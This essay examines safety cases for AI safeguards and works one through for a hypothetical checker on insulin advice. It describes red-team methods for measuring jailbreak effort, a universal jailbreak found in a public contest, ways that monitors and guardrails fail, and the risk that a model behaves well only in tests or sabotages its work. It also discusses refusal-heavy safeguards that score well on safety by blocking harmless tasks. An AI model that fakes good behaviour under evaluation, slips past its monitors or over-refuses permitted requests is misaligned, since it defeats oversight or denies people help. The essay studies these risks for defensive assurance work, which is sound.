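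The claim is more useful as a reminder to list the information available to each check when it runs. It also clarifies how to combine failure rates. The three stages protect against different failures, so none of them is a backup for another. If each fails 1% of the time, the chance that at least one fails can be as high as 3%, but no higher, however their failures are correlated. Treating the stages as redundant and multiplying their rates would wrongly give one in a million.

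## Published safety case proposals for AI safeguards

A miss rate, whether for one checker or several together, is evidence, but someone still has to argue from it that a service is safe enough to run. Since 2024, researchers have published outlines of such arguments for AI systems, mostly about catastrophic risks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two forms for deliberate misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model cannot do the harmful thing, so safeguards hardly matter. In a mitigation-based case, the developer accepts that the model can do it and argues that the safeguards are enough. The insulin service needs a mitigation-based case, because the assistant can plainly write dangerous advice.

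### A safety case for safeguards against misuse

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a mitigation-based case for a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm, for instance with a pathogen. The paper defines a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer trains the assistant to refuse harmful requests, checks customers' identities, screens requests and answers with classifiers, and bans suspicious accounts. It also pays for reports of jailbreaks and retrains its models against known jailbreaks every 24 hours.

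The developer wants to show that the assistant adds less than some threshold T to expected harm, measured perhaps in deaths per year. Clymer and colleagues leave T blank. Because attackers leave no stable failure rate, the developer measures effort:

1. Threat experts write a set of harmful requests covering each stage of the harmful project, and keep it from the team that builds the safeguards.
2. A red team, people paid to get past the safeguards, tries to get the requests answered by any wording it likes. The developer grades each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded assistant's).
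3. For each member, the developer plots requests answered against time spent.
4. The developer adds time for account bans. It tells members when it would have banned them, and a separate red team measures how long it takes to get a new account. If a member works for 10 hours and would have lost two accounts, each taking 20 hours to replace, the total is 50 hours.
5. The developer combines the curves and extends them beyond the longest test.

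The evaluation is designed to make the attack easier than it would be for a novice. The red team can start with the easiest requests, and the developer hires people who have a record of evading safeguards, earn bonuses for success and own no shares in the company. Even so, *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026) advises reading red-team results only as evidence about the search the testers ran. Counting bans improves on common practice. According to GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, current evaluations largely focus on safeguards in the model itself and leave gaps around access controls and monitoring after release.

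### Turning effort into expected harm

Fifty hours of work might deter almost everyone or almost no one. Clymer and colleagues therefore feed the effort curve into an "uplift model". Let a be the number of attempts per year, D the damage from a successful one, f(t) the distribution of how long attackers will persist, and p(t) the chance that an attempt lasting t succeeds. Then

expected harm per year = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

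The developer calculates this for a world without the assistant and again for a world with the guarded assistant. The difference is the uplift. Experts estimate p(t) for the unguarded assistant from tests of its capabilities, and the safeguards delay it. If an attacker makes Q requests per day and needs E(r) extra days to get r of them past the safeguards, then

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

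In other words, the attacker gets the same help later, and some attackers give up first. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which there are 20 attempts a year, the safeguards double the time everything takes, and 15 days with the unguarded assistant achieves nothing:

| Attacker gives up after | Share of attackers | Success, no assistant | Success, unguarded | Success, guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
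| 30 days | 50% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 60 days | 30% | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| 120 days | 20% | 3% | 10% | 5% |
| Expected successes per year | | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.32 |

The unguarded assistant adds 0.72 successes a year and the guarded one adds 0.14. If T corresponds to 0.2, the developer may release only the guarded version.

The formula underestimates risk when safeguards are very effective. If they made everything take four times as long, the 120-day attacker would have a 2% chance of success, less than the 3% without any assistant. Expected successes would fall to 0.08 a year, as if releasing the assistant had prevented attacks. The error comes from assuming that attackers keep making the same requests however long the answers take, when a sensible attacker would stop using the assistant. A cautious developer would use the higher of the success rates with and without the assistant. Clymer and colleagues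 acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but say that developers can make all of them conservative.

They also call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, many of them from surveys of experts. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue for measuring uplift in studies with people, as the additional harm a user could do with the model compared with conventional tools. Experiments on harmless stand-in tasks could improve the success curves, but they wouldn't show how many people will attempt an attack or when those people will give up.

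### One month to respond

After launch, the red team keeps working, and the developer promises to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access within a month of a forecast that risk will exceed the threshold T. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month deadline arbitrary. To check whether it is short enough, they simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes every safeguard useless. Risk began to climb quickly, but with their example settings it took three months to cross the threshold, which leaves time to respond. They define a misuse attempt as taking more than two weeks, and a novice may need months.

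That result assumes that the jailbreak doesn't lead more people to attempt misuse, although publicity about it might. It also assumes that harm happens slowly; Clymer and colleagues leave threats that can cause harm within days as an open problem.

### The same claims with patients instead of attackers

The table lists the claims in the misuse case, the evidence for each, and whether and how each claim applies to the insulin service, where most harm would be accidental.

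| Claim | Evidence in the misuse case | In the insulin service |
|---|---|---|
| C0. The assistant adds less than T to expected harm | All the claims below | Still needed, with harm from false blocks included |
| C1. Only one route to harm matters | Experts' reading of capability tests | False: overdoses, skipped doses and delayed treatment all matter |
| C2.1. The developer corrects problems within a month | A written policy | A month is far too long |
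| C2.2.1.2. The test requests represent real ones | Expert judgment | The claim on which most depends |
| C2.2.1.3. The tested safeguards are no stronger than those in use | A description of the one difference | Still needed |
| C2.2.1.4. The red team is more capable than real attackers | Credentials, pay and resources | No equivalent for accidents |
| C2.2.1.5. The model behaves in tests as it does in use | Reasons to think it neither would nor could fake good behaviour | Still needed |
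| C2.2.2. The time added for bans is not too high | A separate test | Irrelevant: the service cannot ban patients for asking about insulin |
| C2.2.3. The uplift model does not understate risk | Expert judgment | Use demand rate × PFD instead |
| C2.2.4. The simulation covers a sudden collapse of the safeguards | Expert judgment | Fails: harm can follow within hours |
| C2.3. Estimated risk is below T | The model's output | Still needed, from test results |
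| C3. The safeguards stay in place | A written policy, and no likely saboteur outside the company | Still needed, and must cover outages and suppliers' updates |

The effort measure, E(r), is the main part that does not carry over to the insulin case. It has no meaning there because a patient who receives dangerous advice spent no time trying to get it, so the company has to estimate the PFD instead. Expert red teamers are a cautious substitute for novice attackers because they find more weaknesses. Using clinicians in place of patients is not cautious in the same sense and may even hide problems, since clinicians tend to describe symptoms more clearly than someone with falling blood sugar does. The insulin case therefore depends much more on whether the test drafts match real ones.

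The month-long response fails because about 30 unsafe messages would reach patients before the deadline if the checker stopped working altogether and the assistant drafted one a day.

The misuse case does not limit false blocks, so an assistant that refused every request would satisfy C0. This omission may be tolerable when the refused questions concern pathogens, but not when a patient needs to know whether to take sugar.

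The comparison with a world without the assistant is still valid. People already misjudge insulin doses without AI, and a service that prevents more of these mistakes than it causes may be worth having. The company would need to count both the mistakes prevented and the mistakes caused, because the patients helped and the patients harmed may be different people.

In finance, too, the argument fits deliberate misuse better than accidents. The UK AI Security Institute ran more than 20,000 evaluations of whether 14 language models would help with fraud. Graders judged whether the output was ready to use and whether it gave better access to information than a basic web search. The uplift model makes sense for fraud, because a fraudster can weigh the effort of a jailbreak against the likely gain, but not for a trading agent that misunderstands its customer and sells an option with unlimited potential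 losses.

For such agents, C3 is harder to support because the agent may be able to remove the safeguard. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026) scores the documented safeguards of language-model agents that trade options. It gives full marks for order controls only if at least one control outside the model applies to every order and the agent cannot clear it. A safeguard that relies on the model following an instruction gets at most partial credit.

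### AMLAS and the BIG argument

Clymer and colleagues start with a dangerous capability and ask whether safeguards contain it. Researchers at the University of York start with a particular use. Their AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), from 2021, is a pattern for arguing that a model trained for one job, such as recognising pedestrians, is safe enough in that job. It has six stages, which for the insulin checker would require roughly the following:

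- **Scope:** a description of the service and of the safety requirements that fall to the checker.
- **Requirements:** measurable targets, such as a miss rate below 0.001 for each named insulin, whatever the wording.
- **Data:** reasons to believe that the drafts are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
- **Training:** a record of how developers chose and trained the model.
- **Verification:** results on drafts that the developers did not use.
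- **Deployment:** evidence that the checker still meets its requirements inside the live service.

AMLAS suits a company that trains its own classifier better than one that rents a model, because the renter would lack most of the evidence for the data and training stages. Under AMLAS, the company must also choose and defend the 0.001 figure itself.

The Balanced, Integrated and Grounded (BIG) argument, by Habli and colleagues, places AMLAS inside a larger case, alongside arguments about the whole system, ethics and general-purpose models. In the insulin service, the system argument would cover the maximum-dose rule and the nurses. The ethics argument would have to justify trade-offs, such as a lower threshold that catches more dangerous advice but often blocks messages to patients who write in a second language. The argument about general-purpose models relies on capability tests, independent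 audits and red teaming.

A rented language model with a written insulin policy falls partly under AMLAS and partly under the general-purpose argument. BIG can accommodate both, so for clinical harm it is a better starting point than the misuse case. But a company would still need its own method for combining a supplier's red-team results with a miss rate measured on insulin drafts, because BIG's outline has no formula comparable to the uplift model. Because BIG is broad, good work on privacy and fairness could also obscure a weak safeguard unless reviewers insist on seeing the miss rate separately.

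### The January 2026 templates

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers reusable parts for safety cases instead of one argument. A claim can assert a property, state a constraint or concern a capability. The argument for it can be a demonstration, a comparison, a causal explanation, a judgment about risk or an appeal to norms. The paper sorts evidence into seven families: empirical tests, mechanistic evidence, comparisons, expert opinion, formal methods, records from use, and models.

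For the insulin checker, the claim "delivers no dose above the prescribed maximum" is a constraint, which the company could support by analysing the code of the maximum-dose rule. The claim "misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 dangerous drafts" needs empirical tests. Sorting the claims this way would let a reviewer see where the company has offered expert opinion instead of a test, but not whether 4,603 drafts are enough. The categories overlap by design, so two companies may still label the same evidence differently.

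Lee and colleagues also provide patterns for four common difficulties: risks that developers discover only through testing, the lack of a reliable right answer, models that keep changing, and decisions based on a threshold. Without a right answer to test against, a company can argue that its system is no worse than the one it replaces. They recognise that this argument is weaker because the older system may never have been certified. If an insulin company showed that its service was no worse than a telephone helpline whose error rate nobody had measured, that would be little evidence that the service was safe. Their real-world case study is a system for evaluating government tenders, where mistakes don't threaten anyone's life.

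Under these proposals, a company would keep its safety case in a tool that updates it after each test. An accredited outsider or government body would then check the case, and a registry would keep approved versions. The tool can easily record a supplier's update to the model, but someone still has to decide which claims the update undermines. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) says methods for detecting invalid evidence and identifying the claims it affects remain largely unspecified.

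### Safeguards in real use

Anthropic built classifiers that screen requests and answers for help with weapons of mass destruction. In early 2025, it reported that they cut the success rate of a large set of generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Outside testers had spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an earlier version without finding a universal jailbreak, but that version refused too many harmless requests. In a public contest that February, four people passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

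Anthropic deployed the classifiers with its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025. More recent outside evidence comes from FAR.AI's August 2026 tests, which found no universal attack on Claude Fable 5. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the full report, states that the testers automatically combined more than 60 common jailbreak techniques, and it attributes the most robust safeguards to more than a year of work on several layers. The public version omits details that could help attackers, but governments and established security researchers can request them. An assessor would need those details because the score alone is not enough to judge an attack test.

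These results are unusually useful because they cover misses, false blocks and outside review, but they don't amount to a safety case. The 4.4% describes a set of attack prompts, so it is not the probability of failure on demand (PFD) in real use. Nobody can tell from it how much harm remains or whether that amount is acceptable.

Anthropic has argued a fuller case in a pilot report on the risk that a model might sabotage its work. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk hosted by FAR.AI, an Anthropic speaker calls the report the first document from a frontier laboratory that could reasonably count as a safety case for loss of control. Working on a real deployment exposed constraints that hypothetical cases had missed, and Anthropic has committed to similar reports for future models that advance the frontier. However, the case concerns the model's own conduct,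 so an insulin company could reuse the report's structure but would need different evidence.

Figures from commercial guardrails are closer to what an insulin company might collect. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) reports false blocks below 1% and false allows below 2% across AI agents in production. These figures come from the guardrail's builders and cover malicious or off-topic users. The builders note that acceptable error rates depend on the application. If the insulin checker missed 2% of dangerous drafts, one would get through about every 50 days.

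*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) also provides some evidence about response times. It describes a guardrail from Sangfor, a Chinese security company, and an automated system that retrains it. From April to June 2026, the company identified 15 kinds of threat that the guardrail had let through in live traffic. The automated system closed 14 of these gaps, and staff took over the other, an attack in a less widely used language. Previously, staff could handle three or four a month. A record like this supports C2.1 far better than a written promise does, but it covers only threats that somebody noticed, all of which had already got past the guardrail.

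### Arguments written to persuade

Employees who write the safety case for a product their company wants to launch will tend to look for evidence that supports each claim. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, reply that a properly made case collects evidence about risks throughout development. In their view, Greenblatt's complaint applies to "paper safety", where managers use a document to rubber-stamp a decision they have already made.

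Feakins and colleagues criticize how AI researchers have used safety cases. In many of the published outlines, the argument for safety is that developers found nothing wrong when they tested the system before release. Aerospace engineers can point to decisions made throughout an engine's design, and bird-strike testing is only one step among many. The misuse case is open to this criticism because it covers attacks and monitoring in detail but includes very little about how the developer designed the classifiers. An insulin company with a rented model can't supply that design history either, but it can document its own decisions, such as leaving dose calculations to ordinary software.

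They also criticise Clymer and colleagues' AI safety case for attaching evidence directly to a claim, with no argument in between. It supports several claims with only the words "expert assessment", so a reader cannot tell which experts the developer asked, what they saw or whether any of them disagreed.

Good intentions are a weak remedy for bias. It helps more to give somebody the job of finding defeaters. The misuse case contains a good target in C2.2.1.3, the claim that the tested safeguards are no stronger than those in use:

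1. In use, the developer retrains against new jailbreaks every 24 hours. In the test, it also does so whenever a red-team member has had three requests answered.
2. The tested safeguards therefore adapt faster than the real ones, which would normally make the test too generous.
3. Clymer and colleagues call the change conservative because their hypothetical experts judge that a novice cannot benefit from more than three answers a day.
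4. A reviewer could object that a novice who finds a universal jailbreak might save 100 answers in an afternoon and read them over the next month.

The developer could answer this defeater by testing with daily retraining only, or by limiting how many sensitive questions an account can ask per day. Either would be an improvement, and nobody would need to judge how persuasive the whole document is. If the developer has no answer, the defeater should stay in the case, where the decision-maker can see it.

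Another idea is to have opponents write a "risk case" arguing that the system is too dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that British defence authorities have considered and rejected risk cases, whose inventors meant them to replace safety cases. That history is a reason to keep safety cases, but only a weak reason not to commission an opposing argument as well. Defeaters serve much the same purpose as a risk case, but each is smaller and easier to resolve.

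Defeaters are less useful if the developer chooses the reviewers and decides which objections count. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) similarly criticizes AI developers' safety frameworks because the developer selects the risks, sets the thresholds and then judges its own safeguards sufficient. An outside assessor, like the one Lee and colleagues propose, can check the evidence and add defeaters. Someone other than the developer should also choose T, because how much risk to impose on patients or the public is not an engineering question. *The Illusion of Evaluation* lists what the decision-maker should state, including the attackers considered, the testing budget, the uncertainty they will accept and any attacks left unexamined. Writing these down before testing would make it harder to adjust them to fit the results.

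### How sure can anyone be of a long argument?

The table of misuse claims lists 11 claims below C0. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure of each. If the doubts are unrelated, the chance that all 11 hold is 0.95¹¹, or about 57%. If only one claim can fail at a time, the chance is 45%, and if the claims are either all true or all false, it is 95%. The assessor usually can't tell which case is closest, so even careful judgments about each claim leave the combined chance somewhere between 45% and 95%. C0 could also be true when one of its supporting claims is false, so none of these figures is the chance that the system is safe enough.

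It is more useful to ask how the decision would change if a particular claim were wrong. In the uplift example, the guarded assistant added 0.14 successes a year against a limit of 0.2. With 40 attempts a year instead of 20, it would add 0.28 and exceed the limit. Nobody can count would-be attackers to within a factor of two, so the developer would need a larger margin, and more tests of the classifiers would not settle the case. For the insulin checker, the decision would probably be sensitive to the operational profile, because doubling the share of pump questions could nearly double the PFD.

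### Better scores do not guarantee a safer service

A safeguard can also earn high safety scores without making anyone safer. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) examines guardrails that predict the consequences of an agent's next action and give the agent that prediction as feedback. With one model, replacing the predictions with irrelevant text raised the safety score by 3.5 points and lowered task completion by 10.5 points. Fully inverting the feedback produced a safety score of 90.1 out of 100 but a task completion score of only 13.7. An agent that finishes almost nothing has few chances to do harm, so the high safety score was not evidence that the predictions were good.

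Interventions can also cause new harm. *AgentGuard* (2026) compares a coding agent's behaviour with and without a guardrail. Reviewers found that the guardrail prevented an abnormal action in 129 runs and made matters worse in 32. In seven of those 32, the agent did something abnormal that it had not done without the guardrail. The overall result is good, but counting only the abnormal actions prevented would have missed all seven. The insulin company should likewise check whether blocking a message leads the assistant to write a worse one.

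Some tests give a safeguard information it would lack in use. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) studies a defence that rechecks requests, including some that attackers had disguised, for example as computer code. The defence appeared to cut the attack success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by 63 percentage points when it could read the original request, but cut it by only 3 points when it saw just the disguised version, as it would in real use. The insulin checker's score would be similarly inflated if every test draft came with a correct prescription but some live records were out of date.

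An accurate verdict from a safeguard is useless if the surrounding software loses it. *Monitor-Validity Failures* (2026) documents 18 cases, across 11 groups of software projects, in which the path between a safeguard and the rest of the system could break. In one, the detector picked up the evidence, but the software dropped it before anything could act on it. The remedy is to plant a known forbidden text at the point where the software has changed, then check that the monitor detects it and that the system responds correctly.

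All of this is a reason not to use a safeguard's score as the top claim in an assurance case, but it isn't a reason to reject assurance cases. An author can make a claim about the whole service, and a reviewer can list these failures as defeaters. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing systems from end to end on a sample of real use, with extra cases for attacks, changed conditions and severe harm. It also recommends that developers report what the system handled automatically, what it escalated and where the dangerous failures occurred. For the insulin service, a planted draft should therefore follow the same route as a real message, up to the lock that prevents delivery. The test should record whether the message would have reached the patient and, if not, what the patient would have received instead.

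## An example case for a safeguard on insulin advice

A complete case for the insulin checker needs a number at every step from the messages it reads to the patients who might be hurt. Every figure below is an assumption, because some are invented and the published ones come from other patients and mostly from older models. A real company would have to replace them with its own measurements.

### The top claim and its context

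The company claims that its service causes serious harm at most once in 500 days for every 10,000 patients. Serious harm means death or treatment by an ambulance crew or hospital, including harm from advice that the checker wrongly withholds. The claim covers adults with type 1 diabetes who write in English, use one of four named insulins and have a current prescription on file. It excludes anyone trying to defeat the checker. The company runs its own fixed copy of the model with repeatable settings.

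The checker receives the draft, the conversation, the prescription, and recent glucose readings and insulin doses, but not the assistant's reasoning. This choice follows *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, in which Ghafouri (2026) planted single errors in 416 records of AI agents working in a simulated hospital system and asked six open models to judge them. Models that saw only the agent's final answer could not tell faulty runs from correct ones. Adding patient data helped greatly, but adding the agent's reasoning brought no overall gain and made the models worse at noticing misreported clinical values.

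| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Messages drafted | 10,000 a day, one per patient |
| Dangerous drafts | 1 in 10,000, or one a day |
| Chance that a delivered dangerous message causes serious harm | 1 in 4 |
| Tolerable serious harm from misses | One in 1,000 days |
| Tolerable serious harm from false blocks | One in 1,000 days |
| False-block rate | 1% of harmless messages |

### Where the numbers come from

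The harm limit is small compared with the risk these patients already face. McCoy, Lipska and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Cumulative Multimorbidity, Glycemic Control, and Medication Use*, counted 36 emergency visits and hospital admissions for low blood sugar a year per 1,000 Americans taking both long-acting and mealtime insulin. That is about 361 a year for 10,000 patients, and the limit would add 0.73, or 0.2%. Other counts are higher, such as the 82 ambulance-treated episodes per 1,000 people with type 1 diabetes in *Temporal changes in frequency of severe hypoglycemia treated by emergency medical services*.

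The company can't use hospital statistics to check whether the service stays within its limit. Chance alone would move a yearly total of 361 visits up or down by about 19, so even seven extra visits a year, ten times the limit, would not stand out. The argument therefore has to rely on the demand rate and the PFD.

The best large source on the chance of harm is *Therapeutic errors involving diabetes medications reported to United States poison centers* (Giarman, Hays and colleagues, 2024). Between 2000 and 2021, the centres recorded 73,843 insulin errors outside healthcare facilities. Of these, 9,339 (about one in eight) had a serious outcome, a category that starts at pronounced or prolonged symptoms. In 215 cases the outcome was life-threatening or disabling, and two people died. But these callers had noticed the error and received expert advice, whereas a patient who trusts a bad message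 may not call anyone. *A Longitudinal Assessment of the Quality of Insulin Prescribing* cites studies in which up to a quarter of insulin errors caused harm. One in four is therefore a cautious estimate of the chance of harm, though not the worst case.

The share of dangerous drafts is the least certain figure. In *Accounting for Insulin-on-board in Large Language Model Advice about Pediatric Hyperglycemia*, Healey, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked chatbots what to do about a child's high glucose. They counted answers that recommended insulin at once without an adequate warning about insulin still active from an earlier dose, because overlapping doses can cause dangerously low glucose. The share of such answers ranged from 34% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 98% for ChatGPT's chat interface. If one message in 1,000 contained this question and a third of the answers were dangerous, the service would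 have more than three times the assumed number of dangerous drafts.

The failure almost disappeared when the question mentioned a recent dose or meal. The assistant should therefore get the patient's recent doses from a pump or connected pen, or ask for them, before it discusses a correction. Even then, a rate of one dangerous draft in 10,000 is only a target. To support it with 99% confidence, clinicians would have to review 46,050 ordinary drafts and find nothing dangerous. At a minute each, the review would take about 19 working weeks, longer than the checker's own test.

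### The PFD and the test plan

Serious harm from misses depends on three quantities:

serious harms per day = dangerous drafts per day × PFD × chance of harm

With a limit of one in 1,000 days, 0.001 = 1 × PFD × 0.25, so the PFD must be at most 0.004. If the company is 99% confident in its bound on the demand rate and 99% confident in its bound on the PFD, it can be at least 98% confident that both hold, but the calculation still assumes that the chance of harm is correct.

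By the formula for a test with no misses, a PFD of 0.004 takes 1,149 dangerous drafts. For each one, a grader judges what the patient would have received. Three adjustments raise the number:

| Adjustment | Miss rate to show | Drafts without a miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0040 | 1,149 |
| The grader recognises only 90% of dangerous results | 0.0036 | 1,277 |
| 1 in 1,000 demands comes from outside the tested conditions | 0.0027 | 1,702 |
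| Drafts come in related groups of five, with a correlation of 0.1 | 0.0027 | 2,383 |

The allowance for outside conditions follows Kläs and colleagues, who assume that a model fails on every input it was never meant to handle, such as one from a patient who has borrowed someone else's insulin without saying so. If such patients account for 1 in 1,000 demands, these assumed failures use up a quarter of the permitted PFD before testing starts.

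Groups of related test cases are hard to avoid because a clinician who has just thought of one missed-meal case tends to write several. Healey and colleagues built their 600 prompts from 120, which combined six glucose values with 20 descriptions of a child. That design is fine for comparing chatbots, but it would be a poor basis for a confidence bound that treated the prompts as 600 independent tests.

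A good checker could easily fail this plan. One with a true PFD of 0.0005, eight times better than required, would get through all 2,383 drafts without a miss only about a third of the time. If the company plans from the start to allow three misses, the same checker has roughly a four in five chance of passing, but the test then needs about 5,200 drafts, which would take one clinician 11 weeks at five minutes per draft.

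### Who grades the results

The 90% in the table needs its own evidence. Many medical benchmarks use a language model to mark answers against a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should contain or avoid. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) planted single errors in medical answers and had them marked again. The most common result was an unchanged score. Dosage errors were among the hardest to catch, although the clinicians who reviewed a sample agreed that these errors mattered. A rubric might reward "recommends a correction dose" without specifying how many units would be wrong.

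An automated grader can do much better with a narrow question. Healey and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to decide whether an answer recommended insulin without an adequate warning, and its agreement with a human annotator was 0.94 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The insulin company could tell its grader the specific danger in each test draft and ask only whether the final message still contains it. The company would still need clinicians to look for new dangers that the assistant added when rewriting a blocked draft.

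Clinicians should grade without seeing the checker's verdict. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025), an expert reviewed patients' records with a language model's findings on the screen and agreed with the model about whether there was a problem in 95.7% of cases. When the researchers reran the model, its answers changed so often that they would have expected agreement of at most 87.8%. They attribute the difference to the expert being swayed by the model's findings.

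Clinicians also disagree about what is dangerous. In the study by Farrow and colleagues, pairs of reviewers agreed in 69% of cases on whether an error would change diagnosis or treatment. Kläs and colleagues would add the whole rate of labelling errors to the failure rate, and in their stop-sign example a labelling error rate of 0.1% cut the permitted misses from 149 to 64. A rate of 1% would leave the insulin checker with no permitted misses. The company can reduce the problem by testing only on drafts that two clinicians independently call dangerous, but its claim then covers little borderline advice.

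### A hundred false blocks a day

At a false-block rate of 1%, the checker withholds about 100 harmless messages a day and receives about one dangerous draft. If a nurse needs two minutes to review each withheld message, finding that one draft takes more than three hours of work a day.

The 1% false-alarm rate is ambitious. Rates in Ghafouri's experiment ran from 1% to 14%, and the model with the lowest rate missed 29% of the errors. The system that Normand and colleagues tested flagged 12 of the 71 patients who had no problem. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), a checking model rejected 606 claims in answers about heart disease, and manual review found that only 284 were errors.

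Some false blocks will withhold urgent advice. *Prevalence and Incidence of Hypoglycaemia in 532,542 People with Type 2 Diabetes* estimates that people on insulin have 23 mild or moderate episodes of low blood sugar a year, with a very wide margin of error. Across 10,000 patients, that is about 640 episodes a day. If patients ask the assistant for help with one in six of these episodes, urgent messages make up 1% of the total, and the checker wrongly blocks the reply to about one urgent message a day.

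The limit for false blocks then allows serious harm after one in 1,000 of these. Dividing the 23 lows by the hospital rate from McCoy and colleagues suggests that about one low in 650 ends in hospital anyway. The fixed emergency instructions would therefore have to prevent about a third of these hospital cases. That seems achievable, though the two studies covered different patients, and someone who asks for help may be in more trouble than most. When a glucose reading is low, ordinary software can send the fixed instructions immediately, so the company should not rely on the checker's verdict here at all.

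### Adding a dose limit

A fixed maximum dose would miss the overlapping doses that Healey and colleagues studied, because each dose can be normal on its own. *AIDCare*, a prototype for managing diabetes, has a calculator that accounts for earlier doses:

dose = min(Dmax, max(0, C/ICR + (G − target)/ISF − IOB))

Here C is the carbohydrate in the meal in grams, ICR the grams that one unit of insulin covers, G the current glucose, ISF the fall in glucose per unit, IOB the insulin still active, and Dmax the maximum dose. Suppose a patient with a glucose of 260 and a target of 110 is about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate. If one unit covers 10 grams or lowers glucose by 50, the meal needs 6 units and the correction needs 3. With 4 units still active, the right dose is 5. An assistant that failed to subtract the active insulin would suggest 9 units, which a fixed maximum of 10 would allow but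 software that blocks anything above the calculated dose would stop.

In *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control*, Sarkar (2026) adds another rule to a simulated insulin pump run by a language model. When glucose is near the low range and falling quickly, ordinary software blocks all extra insulin. Glucose still reached dangerous extremes. The best version had a failure rate of 1.6% in simulated adults, compared with 0.35% for a standard method that knew about meals in advance.

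This example assumes that 60% of dangerous drafts exceed the calculated dose. The limit fails on some of these because its information is wrong, and the checker may rely on the same information. *Assessment of Insulin-related Knowledge among Healthcare Professionals in a Large Teaching Hospital* reports that the insulin error staff described most often was prescribing the wrong form of insulin. Meal estimates can be wrong too. *Accuracy of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek in Carbohydrate Counting* found that chatbots occasionally overestimated a meal's carbohydrates by more than 10 grams, which would add a unit of insulin for the patient above. If both safeguards receive that estimate, both will allow the extra unit.

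The table gives the miss rate that the learned checker must reach on drafts the dose limit cannot catch, after the allowance for patients outside the tested conditions. The draft counts include all earlier adjustments.

| Arrangement | Miss rate the checker needs | Drafts without a miss |
|---|---|---|
| No dose limit | 0.0030 (on all dangerous drafts) | 2,383 |
| Limit fails on 1 in 100 overdoses, independently of the checker | 0.0074 | 966 |
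| Limit fails on 1 in 500 overdoses, and the checker misses the same ones | 0.0045 | 1,587 |
| Limit fails on 1 in 100 overdoses, and the checker misses the same ones | None is low enough | – |

In the last row, shared failures alone contribute 0.6 × 0.01, or 0.006, to the PFD, and that contribution exceeds 0.004. Correcting the records would therefore help, whereas improving the checker would not. Staff could compare a random sample of records with the pens and pumps that patients actually have. They would need 2,301 records without an error to support an error rate below 1 in 500.

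### Which claim the evidence can carry

The third row is the most realistic version of the full claim, and it needs a checker that misses fewer than 1 in 200 of the harder drafts. Published results are well short of that. In Ghafouri's experiment, six models individually caught between 71% and 96% of the planted errors. A majority vote of the six caught 87%, a set of programmed rules caught 71%, and the vote and the rules together caught 97%. The combination worked well because the rules and the models missed different kinds of errors. For example, the rules caught only 30% of errors in which a dose or reading had the wrong unit, while the models averaged 99%.

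Adding layers of safeguards does not always reduce errors so much. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) reports that programmed rules reduced the share of tasks with a high-severity error from 19.4% to 16.7%, and that adding a language-model checker reduced it only to 13.2%.

Normand and colleagues report the most encouraging result. Their system flagged all 206 patients who had a medication problem, which by the usual formula supports a miss rate below 2.2% with 99% confidence. But on repeated runs the system flagged the same patients only 96.4% of the time, so a typical single run would have missed about seven of them. It also identified every problem correctly in only 121 of the 206 patients. Both this study and Ghafouri's used open models from 2025 or earlier. Current models may do considerably better, but the company cannot claim this in its case until it has tested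 one.

Suppose the company's checker misses 3% of the harder drafts. Including shared failures and patients outside the tested conditions, the PFD would be about 0.014, and misses would cause serious harm about once in 280 days instead of once in 1,000. The company could demonstrate this weaker claim with only 237 drafts, and a regulator might accept it where patients would otherwise have no advice overnight. To keep the original limit, the company could have nurses approve every message that changes, skips or repeats a dose. That approval step would be enough if those messages contained about three quarters of the dangerous drafts and the nurses caught nearly all of them.

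### Defeaters and conditions for withdrawal

A reviewer should expect an answer to at least these doubts:

| Reason for doubt | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Clinicians' drafts are easier to catch than the assistant's own mistakes | Separate miss rates for the two kinds of draft |
| The grader overlooks dangerous messages | Its results on known dangerous messages that staff have slipped into its queue |
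| The assistant writes more than one dangerous draft a day | The review of 46,050 ordinary drafts |
| The dose limit and the checker rely on the same wrong record | The comparison of 2,301 records with patients' own devices |
| A delivered mistake causes harm more often than one time in four | Follow-up of every known miss; if all caused harm, the PFD would have to be 0.001 |
| Emergency instructions arrive too late or confuse people | Timed drills with patients, including at night |

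The company keeps the monthly limit on planted drafts described earlier, under which six misses in 300 suspend the service. For this case it adds four more conditions:

- Staff trace two serious harms to the service within three months. If the top claim only just holds, the chance of this in any one quarter is about 1.5%.
- A new sample of records shows that more than 1 in 500 is wrong.
- Clinicians find dangerous drafts at a rate clearly above one in 10,000.
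- The nurses can no longer answer urgent messages within the promised time.

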